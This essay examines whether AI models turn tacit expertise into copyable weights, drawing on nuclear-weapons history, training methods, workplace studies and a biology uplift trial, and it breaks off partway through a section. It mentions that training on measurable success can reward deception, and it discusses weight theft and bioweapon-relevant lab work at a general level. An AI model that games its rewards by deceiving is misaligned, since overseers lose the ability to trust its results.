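# Does AI make tacit knowledge copyable, and technological leads easier to steal?

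## What tacit knowledge is and why AI might make it copyable

Tacit knowledge is skill or understanding that its holder cannot fully put into words and that people usually learn from one another through practice. Codified knowledge is knowledge written down in a form others can use, such as a manual, a formula or a computer program. A rival who steals the manuals of a more advanced firm or country gets its codified knowledge but not the skill of the people who wrote them, which the rival has to build up for itself.

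Artificial intelligence may weaken that protection. AI models learn from vast numbers of examples, including expert work, and can do things for which nobody has managed to write down the rules. Those abilities are stored in the model's weights, the numbers set during training, which can be copied as a file. Some people conclude that a thief can now steal a lead based on expertise. Others reply that the file is worth little without chips, surrounding software, people and the know-how to build the next model.

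### Knowing more than one can tell

Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher, gave tacit knowledge its name. He summed up the idea in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) as "we can know more than we can tell". The usual example is riding a bicycle, which most adults can do but very few could explain. A child learns through repeated attempts, wobbling and falling while an adult holds the saddle, rather than from a list of instructions. Once able to ride, the child is no better than the adult at explaining how.

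Laboratory work is similar, according to *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper piece by Mackenzie and Spinardi, two Edinburgh researchers who study the sociology of technology. Someone with plenty of book knowledge who tries a delicate experiment from written instructions alone will fail at first, and will learn slowly if at all. Even an experienced scientist sometimes needs a colleague to demonstrate or a long period of trial and error.

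So people pass on tacit knowledge through apprenticeship. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) models an economy in which novices learn only by working beside experts. An expert cannot sell the skill directly. Nobody can spell it out, so no court could check whether the expert had taught it, and no lender could repossess it from a novice who had borrowed to pay for it. Novices instead accept low wages to work near the best people. Each expert has room for only so many novices, which limits how fast the best practice can spread. The model is theoretical, and it makes apprenticeship look more effective than it is by assuming that a novice always ends up as good as the mentor. It still explains why a leader's expertise spreads slowly even when nobody is guarding it.

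Ide notes, following the economic historian Joel Mokyr, that people usually need tacit knowledge to interpret written instructions and adapt them to their own situation. A stolen manual is therefore most useful to someone who already has much of the skill.

### Collins's three kinds

In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied how scientists learned to build a new kind of laser. He found that learning to build it was more like learning a language than collecting bits of information. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins divided tacit knowledge into three kinds because he had come to think that writers on the subject, himself included, had been treating different things as one.

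- *Relational* tacit knowledge is unsaid but sayable. Someone may be keeping it secret, or may not realise that the other person needs to hear it.
- *Somatic* tacit knowledge is in the body: the balance of a cyclist, for instance.
- *Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a society and its shared practice. The rules of a language are the standard case, and so is the understanding that lets a cyclist get through traffic.

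Skills normally combine more than one kind of tacit knowledge. Cycling to work, for example, takes both balance and road sense. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers, Collins adds that the three kinds feel alike to the learner, who in each case has to spend time with someone who already knows. Much of what the laser builders were missing turned out to be relational, meaning that their colleagues could have told them bit by bit if anyone had known what to mention.

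Collins thinks that people could in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit, but that nobody can yet foresee how to do so for collective knowledge. In his example of a master baker, machines can take over much of the work, but the judgement of how far a loaf may stray from the ideal and still be acceptable comes from the society that eats the bread. He limits this claim to what can be foreseen now, since a future theory of social life might change it.

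A spy who knows what to ask can get relational knowledge, so a lead that rests on it was never very safe. Collective knowledge is much harder to steal, at least by the older methods. Because the kinds of tacit knowledge usually come mixed, it is difficult to tell from outside which kind protects a given lead.

Collins also denies that machines have any knowledge, arguing that they do not share human social life. The question of copying mostly does not depend on settling this dispute, because a thief wants a model for the work it can do, and Collins himself recommends starting from the idea that to know something is to know how to do something.

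### The bomb as a test case

The best-known study of tacit knowledge as a barrier to copying is MacKenzie and Spinardi's *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They argued that the skill of designing a bomb is held partly in people, "rather than words, equations, or diagrams". If they are right, states should find it slow to copy a design, and the skill should fade if a generation of designers retires without successors. MacKenzie's essay collection *Knowing Machines* (1996) reprints the study and has the fullest version of the evidence.

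Part of that evidence is that the physicists badly underestimated the job. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, soon to direct the Los Alamos laboratory, thought three experienced men and about as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. By 1945 the laboratory had a technical staff of around 3,000, many of them working on practical engineering that the physics had not prepared anyone for.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of the American weapons laboratories. By then the designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, built on well-established physics and adjusted to match test results. But they insisted that the programs only approximated reality, and that knowing when to trust them took judgement, which younger designers picked up by working alongside senior ones. Interviewees said a newcomer took five years to become useful and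 perhaps ten to be fully trained. One designer had tried and failed to put all of this knowledge into a classified textbook.

The Soviet Union, Britain and Pakistan all took years to copy nuclear weapons, even with detailed knowledge of existing designs. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who was spying for the Soviet Union, passed on a detailed description of the American bomb, with a diagram. Soviet designers had Stalin's full backing but needed four years to reproduce it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. Britain had more than twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos and could write down what they remembered. It began its programme in 1947, was forced to depart from the design it meant to duplicate, and tested a weapon in 1952. The British could list the bomb's parts but often did not know how to make them. According to US officials, Pakistan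 received a proven design from China and still spent several years on one part of it.

Iraq's nuclear weapons programme comes closest to the present question, because Iraq bought tools with skill built into them. Before 1991 it acquired specialised foreign machinery and relevant computer programs, had ample computing power, and searched the open literature thoroughly. It still had no working weapon when the Gulf War stopped the programme. The delay had more than one cause, since an Israeli air raid destroyed a reactor in 1981, but a shortage of skilled people held back almost everything Iraq tried.

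MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that none of this is a measurement. Each of these states had to produce the nuclear material as well as design the weapon, and the dates don't show how long each task took. Some designers had a motive to stress that they were irreplaceable, because they were arguing against a test ban, although colleagues who favoured a ban agreed about the role of judgement. Of the four states that moved from the atomic to the hydrogen bomb after the United States, three did so faster than the Americans had. The stolen papers also helped Soviet designers, who could pursue fewer approaches in parallel because they knew that one had worked. The record supports the fairly modest conclusion that a copier with a good description of the weapon still had to recreate the skills. Nobody can say how many months the description saved.

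The argument about loss is more speculative, since no nuclear state has let its designers die out. MacKenzie and Spinardi suggest that after a gap of perhaps two generations, a state would have to reinvent the weapons from whatever drawings and hardware remained. They concede that a state willing to take short cuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly.

### A file that holds a skill

Mechanically, an AI model is a long calculation. The computer turns an input, such as a passage of text, into numbers, then combines them with many other numbers, called weights, by multiplying and adding to produce an output. In symbols, the output is *f*(*x*, *w*), where *x* is the input, *w* is the full set of weights, and *f* is the fixed sequence of operations. A language model's output is a probability for each possible next fragment of text. The software picks a fragment, adds it to the passage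 and runs the calculation again.

Training is the search for good values of the weights *w*. They start out random, so the model at first produces gibberish. The training program feeds in a piece of real text, looks up the probability *p* that the model gave to the fragment that actually came next, and computes a penalty, −log *p*, which is larger when *p* is smaller. It then works out which direction of change in each weight would have reduced the penalty, and moves the weight a tiny step that way. After an enormous number of these steps the model predicts text well, which requires it to have picked up a good deal of what the writers knew. Developers usually then train the model further on demonstrations by skilled people or on its own graded attempts at a task. They choose the examples and the grading, but no one writes the resulting skill into the model as a set of rules.

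Inference is running the trained model to get output. The weights normally stay fixed and only the input changes. Training and inference both need compute (processing power), most of it from specialised chips. Training a leading model uses a very large number of chips for weeks or months. Producing a single answer takes a tiny fraction of that compute, but serving millions of users or running thousands of copies at once takes a great deal.

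A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a pocket diary. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights "are made public for download" (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

A weights file can be copied exactly, like a manual, but with the right software and chips it can also do the work, whereas a manual needs a skilled reader. A skilled person can do the work too, but he cannot be copied, and he may refuse to teach, move to a competitor or retire. A copy of the file has the same abilities as the original, and making one requires no willing teacher or years of apprenticeship. Yet nobody can open the file and read the skill out of it. Each skill is spread over very many weights and each weight contributes to many skills, so no single number stands for a rule of grammar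 or a diagnostic hunch. Researchers can identify some of what goes on inside a model, but they cannot turn the file into a textbook, and asking the model to explain itself gets no further than asking a cyclist how he balances.

Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs (2026), in an argument about what firms are for in *The Human-Machine Knowledge Spiral*, call skill in this form tacit machine knowledge. They write that it "can remain tacit while moving at software speed", whereas human tacit knowledge travels slowly, from person to person. In the older literature, MacKenzie and Spinardi gave computer files as an example of how people store and pass on *explicit* knowledge, and counted tacit knowledge among the main obstacles to putting human expertise into machines. The contents of a weights file are tacit, like a craftsman's skill, but can be copied as easily as a spreadsheet. Had Fuchs been able to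 pass on something like it, he would have handed over some of the designers' judgement along with their drawings.

### The argument in six links

The argument that AI makes technological leads easier to steal has six steps. Here, the leader is the developer with the most capable models, the follower is a rival trying to catch up, and the lead is how many months the follower is behind.

1. *Skill enters the weights.* Training gives a model abilities that experts have and cannot fully spell out.
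2. *The weights are copied.* A thief, an insider or a careless release puts the file in the follower's hands. A weaker variant needs no file: in distillation, the follower trains a model of its own on the outputs of the leader's, so that it acquires some of the same abilities. How often anyone has stolen the weights of a leading model is a separate matter from whether it can happen.
3. *The copy is run.* The follower has the chips and software for inference, and enough of them to matter.
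4. *It does useful work.* The copy performs for its new owner, on the new owner's problems, roughly as it did for the leader.
5. *It speeds the copier's research.* Some of that useful work is the work of building better AI, so the follower improves its own models faster than it otherwise would have.
6. *The lead shrinks.* The follower ends up fewer months behind, after allowing for whatever the leader has done in the meantime.

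Chatterji and colleagues present the first step in this chain as a benefit. They point out that a model trained by one organisation can become the starting point for another's model or product, without anyone having put the knowledge into words. They have partnerships and software sales in mind. The security concern is that the same transfer could happen without the consent of the organisation that trained the model.

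Lasting damage to a lead requires all six links to hold. If the first four hold but the fifth fails, the follower can use a very good model, which could matter a great deal commercially or militarily, but the follower falls behind again as soon as the leader releases the next one. If each link has an 80% chance of holding and the links are independent, the chance that all six hold is about 26% (0.8⁶). The links are probably not independent, because a model good enough to be useful in general is also more likely to be useful in research, so with the same 80% for each link, the combined chance would be somewhat higher.

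Four common replies to the argument all dispute its later links. The compute reply is that a follower short of chips cannot run the copy on a scale that would make much difference. The software reply is that much of a model's usefulness comes from its harness, the programs that give it tools, memory and instructions and run it over many steps, and that the harness is not in the weights file. The organisational reply is that knowledge of any kind becomes productive only inside a group with a shared context for using it, which is how Chatterji and colleagues themselves see the continuing role of the firm. The know-how reply is that the weights hold the finished model's skill, while the leader's researchers keep the algorithmic insight that went into making it, including the techniques and design choices needed to build its successor.

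## How unwritten skill gets into a model's weights

A thief can take a skill from a weights file only if training put it there. Developers mainly do this by training a model to predict text, to imitate demonstrations, to earn good ratings from people, and to score well on tasks that a program can grade. A leading model normally goes through all four kinds of training, and the same file holds the results.

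### Four routes into the weights

Training starts with predicting the next fragment of a text. Suppose a model is processing a cardiologist's case report and must predict the word that names the disease. If it ignores the symptoms, it might give that word a probability of 1%, for a penalty (−log *p*) of about 4.6. If its weights link these symptoms to this disease, it might give the word 50%, for a penalty of about 0.7. Over thousands of reports, small adjustments to the weights build up this link. Nobody has to tell the program anything about hearts, because the adjustments depend only on comparing the model's guesses with the words the cardiologists wrote.

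Most of what experts write, such as case notes, contracts, computer programs and records of chess games, is a product of their skill rather than a description of it. The writer's unspoken judgement affects what comes next in the text, so a model that predicts it well has picked up some of that judgement. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, give the example of an email refusing an employee a pay rise. A language model will probably write something polite and professional, although no programmer defined what a professional email looks like. But a model learns only from what left a trace in its data, and much bodily skill leaves none.

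A model trained only to predict text will continue any text, good or bad, in the manner of whoever seems to be writing. Developers therefore train it further on demonstrations, which are examples of the job done well. The calculation is the same, but the text now comes from people with the skill the developer wants, so the penalty pulls the weights towards what those people would have written. For ChatGPT, human trainers wrote both sides of whole conversations. The developer of a customer-support assistant studied by Brynjolfsson and colleagues used chats between support staff and customers, along with their outcomes, and gave extra weight to the chats of top performers. The simplest way to add such weight is to multiply the penalty on a top performer's chat by, say, two, which doubles its pull on the model's weights. Good support staff have a sense of when to ask another question and when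 to calm an angry customer. The developer did not need them to explain it, because the transcripts showed them doing it.

Many people can tell which of two speeches is better even if they could not write a good one. Developers use this ability by asking people to rank several of the model's answers to the same question, then training a second model on the rankings to score answers. In the usual set-up, the chance that a person prefers answer *A* to answer *B* is 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᵈ), where *d* is the score of *A* minus the score of *B*. A gap of 1 means that about 73% of people would choose *A*. The training program adjusts the scores until they fit the choices people made, then trains the original model to write answers that score well. Tone, tact and relevance all affect the scores, in proportions that no rater could state. When an expert corrects a draft, the corrected version can be used both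 as a demonstration and as an answer preferred to the original.

Reinforcement learning against a score can train a model without expert examples. The developer provides a task and a program that scores the result, for instance by running tests on a piece of code, and the model makes many attempts. Training makes attempts that score above average more probable and those that score below average less probable. Each attempt changes the weights in proportion to (*R* − *b*) × ∇log *p*, where *R* is the attempt's score, *b* is the average score, and ∇log *p* is the direction of change that would make the attempt more probable. If a pass scores 1, a failure scores 0, and two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so *R* − *b* is 0.75 for each pass and −0.25 for each failure.

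The weights come to hold whatever habits led to passes, such as checking an intermediate result or abandoning an unpromising approach early. Some of these may be habits that no human expert has. The developer has to specify what counts as success but not how to achieve it, so this kind of training suits tasks where a right answer is hard to find and easy to check. It also reinforces any other behavior that earns the score. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) point out in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that training on measurable success in areas such as mathematics and coding rewards any strategy that removes an obstacle, including deception.

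### Tacit machine knowledge and the green milk

Chatterji and colleagues name the ways knowledge moves between people and machines, building on the work of Ikujiro Nonaka, a Japanese management scholar. In 1991 Nonaka described innovation as a repeating cycle in which people pick up skills by working together, put some of them into words, combine those words with other written knowledge, and absorb the result through practice until it is second nature. Chatterji and colleagues think the cycle still works but now includes AI, and they add five movements to Nonaka's four.

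- *Encoding* takes written knowledge, such as formulas and experimental records, into a model.
- *Embedding* takes unspoken human skill into a model through people's choices, demonstrations, ratings and corrections.
- *Extraction* goes the other way: the model produces a design or a recipe that people can read and test.
- *Assimilation* happens when people work with a model's proposals for long enough that their own judgement changes.
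- *Machine transfer* takes skill from one model to another, by copying or further training.

Their main example is NotCo, a food company founded in 2015 to make plant-based versions of animal products. Its AI system, Giuseppe, searched ingredient data, chemical analyses and earlier recipes for combinations of plants that might taste and behave like a target such as milk. One early attempt at milk included dill and came out green. The data had made dill look promising, and nothing in it ruled dill out for its colour.

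NotCo responded by having chefs cook Giuseppe's recipes, taste and measure the results, and feed their verdicts back into the system. By 2021 more than twenty chefs and food scientists were testing over a hundred recipes a month. Pineapple and cabbage, a combination hardly any cook would have tried, worked in the milk, which went on sale across the United States in 2020. NotCo then began selling other food companies the use of Giuseppe. It raised $70 million for this business in 2022 and announced a partnership with the chocolate maker Barry Callebaut in 2025.

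All five movements appear in this story. The recipe data was encoding, the chefs' verdicts were embedding, the pineapple recipe was extraction, the chefs' new ideas about what might go into milk were assimilation, and the chocolate deal, if it works out, will be machine transfer. The fact that milk is white, which Giuseppe lacked when it produced green milk, is also an example of what Collins calls relational knowledge, which people could put into words but don't think to. Anyone in the kitchen could have supplied it. A language model trained on a wide range of text would very probably have avoided the mistake, because plenty of writers mention that milk is white.

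The NotCo case is only an illustration, though. Chatterji and colleagues assembled it from press articles, company announcements and patents, and nobody measured how much of the chefs' skill ended up in Giuseppe. After six years of feedback, the company still needed a staff of tasters. Chatterji and colleagues report the announcement of the chocolate partnership but no results from it. They avoid claiming that a product can capture all of a craftsman's tacit knowledge, which sociologists have disputed in the case of a bread-making machine. Aaron Chatterji is also the chief economist of OpenAI, which sells access to the sort of knowledge the paper describes as important, although he and his coauthors state that OpenAI did not support the work.

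The scheme helps with the question of copying mainly because it separates embedding, which needs the experts' cooperation, from machine transfer, which doesn't. It doesn't fit well when a model learns by practising against a score, because the model can then develop a skill nobody had before, whereas all five movements take knowledge from somewhere it already exists.

### Matching experts' output and holding their skill

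A model can match experts' output without holding their skill. Matching their output means giving answers as good as theirs on some set of tasks, while holding their skill means that the weights contain whatever it takes to keep giving good answers when the cases change. A student who has memorised the answers to past exam papers can match the top of the class until the examiner sets a new question. Matching output may be enough for a follower who wants to do a leader's routine work, but a lead in a field that keeps changing depends much more on skill.

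The best-documented case is the customer-support assistant. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had data on 5,172 support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat for a large American software company. Chats averaged about 40 minutes, most of it spent finding out what was wrong. In the autumn and winter of 2020–21, the company gave many of the agents an assistant that ran on GPT-3, an OpenAI language model far weaker than today's. It suggested replies, which the agents could use, edit or ignore, and offered links to internal documents.

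Only two people were available to train agents on the tool, so members of the same team got it at different times. That allowed a before-and-after comparison with colleagues who did not have it yet:

*y*ᵢₜ = δₜ + αᵢ + β·AIᵢₜ + γ·Xᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

Here *y* is the number of problems agent *i* resolves per hour in month *t*. The term δ accounts for whatever affected everyone that month, α for whatever is always true of that agent, and *X* for length of service, while ε is noise. AI equals 1 once the agent has the tool, so β is the tool's effect. The estimate of β was 0.30 extra resolutions an hour on a base of 1.97, or 15%. Managers decided who got the tool first, which would inflate the estimate if they had chosen their best agents. A check using the date when the tool first reached each agent's team gave a larger effect on resolutions.

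The gains went almost entirely to the weaker and newer agents. Agents in the bottom fifth for skill resolved 36% more problems an hour, while the top fifth showed no significant change on that measure and their resolution rates and customer ratings slipped a little. New agents who had the tool from the start resolved 2.5 problems an hour after two months, a level that agents without it took eight to ten months to reach. This pattern is consistent with the weights holding the habits of the top agents, because novices would then be getting advice they lacked and top agents would be getting their own advice back.

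Brynjolfsson and colleagues also looked at what the novices were picking up. They measured how similar low-skilled and high-skilled agents' messages were in meaning, on a scale where 1 is identical. The score was 0.55 before the tool arrived and 0.61 among agents who had it. This increase is larger than it looks, because even the same agent's chats from different months score only about 0.67. But agents accepted about 38% of the tool's suggestions, and pasting in text from the same assistant would make them sound more alike whether or not they had learned anything. The topics that customers raised may also have shifted. The researchers call this analysis only suggestive.

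The outages are better evidence. The assistant sometimes crashed (once because an engineer overloaded it during a test), and agents who were used to it had to work alone. They still finished chats 15 to 25% faster than they had before they got the tool. Agents who had used it for only a month were hardly any faster during an outage, but the advantage grew over the following months. It appeared only among agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the beginning. So some of the top agents' know-how seems to have passed into the weights and from there to other agents, which is what Chatterji and colleagues mean by assimilation. The estimates are noisy because outages were rare, and the researchers could measure only how long chats took during them, not whether the agents solved the problem.

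It is harder to say whether that know-how counts as skill. The tool helped most with moderately unusual problems, cutting chat times by about 14%, against about 10% for the most routine ones, which suggests it did more than repeat stock answers. But it gave no suggestions when it had too little training data on a topic, which is where a human expert is most useful. Some of the benefit may also have come from what GPT-3 could already do, or from quick links to the right document, and the study does not separate these from what the model learned from top performers. To do that, the company would have had to test an assistant that had learned only from average agents. The paper's wording has also become more cautious. Marginal Revolution's *Generative AI at Work* (2023), a post on an economics blog, reproduces the original abstract, which reported suggestive evidence that the model "disseminates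 the potentially tacit knowledge of more able workers". By the November 2024 version, that phrase was gone from the abstract, and the introduction refers to capturing the *behaviors* of the most productive agents.

A later experiment shows why the distinction matters. For *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a similar assistant to randomly selected support agents at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. It drafted a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each chat. Agents with the assistant worked faster and got better ratings from customers. But the share of customers who came back within three days with the same problem did not change, so on average the agents were not solving problems any better. Lower-performing agents again gained the most, while agents in the top fifth got lower ratings and had more repeat contacts. These top agents relied on the tool's suggestions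 less than others did, so the most likely reason is that it disrupted the way they handled several chats at once. Some of the narrowing between weak and strong agents therefore came from the strong ones getting worse, and that part is not evidence of what the weights had learned.

AI help does not always favour novices, however. *Harnessing Abundance* (2026) describes a 2024 field experiment at a telemarketing company, where AI did the routine work of finding likely customers and human agents did the persuading. The skilled agents benefited because they had more energy for the creative part. The less skilled agents got the same stream of difficult customers, didn't know how to win them over, and wished for standard answers. The AI had taken over only the part of the job that people could already codify, so the unwritten skill stayed with the agents who had it. The Alibaba and American assistants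 narrowed the gap because they gave advice on what novices found difficult.

### Can a model put experts' judgement into words?

If a model can absorb a skill its teachers cannot describe, it might also be able to describe it for them. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tested this in maths tutoring. They used 700 real exchanges between tutors and children in the first five years of American primary school. Each exchange ends with a child's mistake, and the data include a novice tutor's reply to it and an expert's. Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert tutors and condensed their answers into a three-step guide: work out the type of error, choose a strategy, and decide what the strategy is for. Cho and colleagues treated this guide as the best explanation experts could give of their own skill.

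They then gave 320 of the exchanges to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and asked it to write out how the experts think. It wrote a longer guide, with eight steps. The researchers tested both guides, first by having GPT-4o follow them when responding to new mistakes, and then in a trial with 456 people who had no experience of maths tutoring. Some of these people got other versions of the model's guide, or no guide. GPT-4o marked all the replies out of ten.

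| Who wrote the replies | Guide | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Experts' own | 0.47 points better than with no guide |
| GPT-4o | Model's, from the exchanges | 0.72 points better than with no guide |
| Novices | None | 0.84 points behind the experts |
| Novices | Experts' own | 0.43 points behind the experts |
| Novices | Model's, from the exchanges | 0.09 points ahead of the experts |

The final figure is too close to zero to show that the novices had overtaken the experts, but they did significantly better than novices with the experts' own guide. The researchers repeated the test on GPT-4o's replies with two models from Anthropic and got broadly the same results. A weaker model, Claude 3 Haiku, wrote guides that did not improve its replies, so the ability to explain what experts do seems to depend on how capable the model is.

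The results are less impressive than the paper's title suggests. The model's guide beat the experts' guide most clearly on how caring the replies sounded. Ratings for usefulness did not differ significantly, either for GPT-4o or for the novices. The second step of the model's guide tells the tutor to begin by acknowledging the student's effort, and about 60% of the novices who had it opened with something like "Great job" or "Good try". The experts' guide also included encouraging the student, but as one option in a long list. So the model seems to have picked out something the experts did habitually but mentioned only in passing, and put it near the top. That is useful, and it is again the kind of knowledge that can be put into words but often isn't.

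GPT-4o's marking raises a further doubt. With no guide at all, its replies scored within 0.05 of a point of the experts', going by the reported differences, even though in one of the paper's examples the unguided reply simply gave the child the answer. Either GPT-4o was already about as good as an expert tutor, or its marking favours the way it writes. Cho and colleagues had eight experienced tutors mark a sample of the replies, and their marks agreed well with GPT-4o's on how caring a reply was (a correlation of 0.79) but only moderately on how useful it was (0.54). General tips on correcting students, taken from two university websites, did about as well overall as the model's guide, although the guide did better on usefulness.

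This experiment tests extraction and does not show that training had put the experts' skill into GPT-4o's weights, which stayed fixed while the model worked from the exchanges it was given. If the method works in other fields, it would weaken the protection of tacit knowledge in a different way, because a rival would need only good records of the leader's experts at work and a capable model to read them, not the leader's weights file. Tutoring by text chat is a favourable case, since the transcript captures nearly everything the expert does. Cho and colleagues say the result may not carry over to work that transcripts capture less fully.

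### The codifier's curse

All but one of the routes into the weights depend on experts, who might be expected to object. Catalini and colleagues call their predicament the codifier's curse: experts are paid to teach away the scarcity that makes them worth paying. Their account is an economic model rather than a set of data. Leaving out some detail, it has the total stock of useful knowledge growing each year by

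δ(*A* + *K*)*H* + β*T*

The first part represents ordinary research. *A* is public knowledge, *K* is what firms keep to themselves, including their data and the weights of their models, *H* is the time people spend on research, and δ is how productive that time is. The second part represents the curse. *T* is the time experts spend using their judgement, and β is the share of it that computer systems record. When a doctor corrects a model's diagnosis or a lawyer rewrites its contract, she also produces a labelled example of how to do her job. Unlike research, this doesn't depend on how much anyone already knows, only on experts continuing to work where a system can log what they do.

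Experts are most valuable for the odd cases that standard methods do not cover. But once an expert resolves such a case and the system logs it, the next model trains on it and the case becomes routine. In the customer-support study, the top agents supplied many of the chats that trained the assistant, but it barely improved their productivity. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that firms may need to pay such people for the training data they produce. They also raise the possibility that top agents who rely on the assistant will stop inventing new solutions, which would leave later versions with less to train on. They found no sign of that in their data, which cover a fairly short period.

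Catalini and colleagues argue that experts won't refuse to teach their skills to models, because they face a version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone does what is best individually and all end up worse off. Suppose ten specialists have the same skill and a developer offers a good fee for teaching it to a model. If one of them teaches it, the skill is no longer scarce for any of them. Each specialist therefore does better by taking the fee, whatever the others do, and the skill gets into the weights even if all ten would have preferred that it didn't.

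The argument is persuasive for common skills, such as reading scans or drafting contracts, because a developer can always find another expert to teach its model. But it assumes that recording experts at work captures what makes them good, which the customer-support and tutoring studies only partly support. It also assumes that no single organisation employs nearly everyone with a given skill. An organisation that does can forbid them to teach outsiders' models, and the prisoner's dilemma no longer applies. It may still want to train its own model on their skill, for the same reasons as everyone else, but doing so would create a file that a rival could copy.

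## Skill that weights do not yet hold

### The baker's twist

In 1985 the Japanese company Matsushita began developing an automatic bread-making machine for the home, but its engineers had trouble with the kneading, which takes a master baker years to learn to do well. Ikuko Tanaka, a software developer on the team, became an apprentice to the head baker of the Osaka International Hotel, who was known for making the best bread in the area. After copying him for a while, she noticed that he twisted the dough as well as stretching it, and the team built a machine that twisted it too.

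Nonaka and Hirotaka Takeuchi retold the story in 1995, claiming that Matsushita had made the baker's tacit knowledge explicit and built it into the machine and its manual. Nobody disputes that Tanaka learned something from the baker. Gourlay, reviewing the evidence for Nonaka's theory, notes that the story served there to illustrate skill passing from one person to another, which is ordinary apprenticeship. The dispute is over whether that skill was then built into the machine.

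Collins and Ribeiro (2007), in *The bread-making machine*, tested the claim by baking bread with and without a machine and comparing what people had to do each time. They used a distinction that Collins had drawn earlier with the philosopher Martin Kusch, between actions people try to perform the same way every time, such as a golf swing (Collins and Kusch's example, repeated by the software-testing website DevelopSense), and actions that have to change with the situation, such as greeting people at weddings and funerals. Machines can copy actions of the first kind, and Collins and Ribeiro concluded that the bread machine copies the mechanical side of only a few of those.

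They argue that the rest of its success comes from the people around it, who buy suitable flour, put in the right amounts, and judge whether the loaf is decent. They call the machine a "social prosthesis" because, like an artificial leg, it depends on what it is attached to. Chatterji and colleagues use the same example, but they need only the weaker claim that the machine carried the twist into kitchens where nobody had met the baker.

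The same dispute applies to an AI model. When a customer-support assistant helps a novice give a good answer, we can say that the weights hold the top agents' skill, or that they hold part of it and the novice supplies the rest. The agents in the American study passed over more than half of the assistant's suggestions, so they were certainly supplying something. If any competent adult can supply the missing part, as with the bread machine, its absence from the weights doesn't protect the leader, but the stolen file is worth much less if only the leader's own experts can supply it.

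It can be hard to tell which of these is the case even when the work is well documented. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) describes a project in which GPT-5, an OpenAI model, designed more than 36,000 experiments for a robotic laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks, with the aim of making a standard protein more cheaply. Over six rounds the cost fell to $422 a gram, against a previous record of $698. People chose the problem, set the target and limited how GPT-5 could vary the recipe. The biggest improvement came in the third round, when the team gave GPT-5 internet access and data-analysis tools and also switched to better biological ingredients, so nobody can say how much of the gain came from the model. Still, most of the work was done without anyone pipetting by hand, which suggests that a laboratory can sometimes do without bodily skill instead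 of copying it.

### A trial with 153 novices

Most laboratories are not robotic, and their work depends on manual skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published test of whether AI can make up for missing laboratory skill. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates with almost no hands-on experience. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use the leading models of the time alongside the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions, they worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks. Three of the tasks formed a core sequence modelled on producing a virus, which is why the study interested people concerned with biological weapons. Participants received safety training but no technical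 instruction, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| Succeeded at growing human cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| The same, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

AI made no detectable difference to completion of the core sequence, the outcome the researchers had chosen in advance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but only the cell-growing result among regular attenders was clearly more than chance. Regular attenders with AI also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. When the researchers split the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

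Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the evidence from all the tasks, which they had not planned to do beforehand. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20 in 100 novices would succeed at a task using only the internet, the best guess is that 28 would succeed with AI, but the interval runs from about 15 to about 52.

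The trial had too few participants for the success rates that occurred. The researchers had assumed that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would complete the core sequence. At the observed rates, even an AI that doubled the odds of success would have had only about a 36% chance of producing a significant result. The trial therefore rules out very large effects from those models, used in that way by those people, but cannot show whether there were moderate ones. Its results also do not cover experts, who can spot a bad suggestion and ask a better question, and it left out buying the materials and setting up a laboratory. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a seat on its advisory board but no authority over the design.

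The trial is weaker evidence about tacit knowledge than it looks, because two of its findings conflict. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which fits the idea that people learn handwork by watching it. But growing cells was supposed to depend most on skills a mentor passes on, such as keeping things sterile and judging by eye whether cells are healthy, and more than half of the internet group managed it in eight weeks with no mentor and no AI. Bodily skill was a smaller obstacle there than the researchers had expected.

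People who cannot tell good advice from bad also do much worse with a model than the model does alone. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* describes a test of difficult virology troubleshooting questions on which leading experts averaged 22%, novices with AI help 28%, and the latest models on their own 55% to 61%. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work. Over the eight weeks, the AI users came to think less of the help they were getting, while the people without AI became more confident that it would have helped.

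### Wrong hands or wrong advice?

A novice who follows good instructions and fails probably lacks practical skill. But if the instructions were wrong, the failure is evidence of a fault in the model and reveals little about the novice's skill. To separate the two cases, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks. Their team came from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, and the research organisation RAND.

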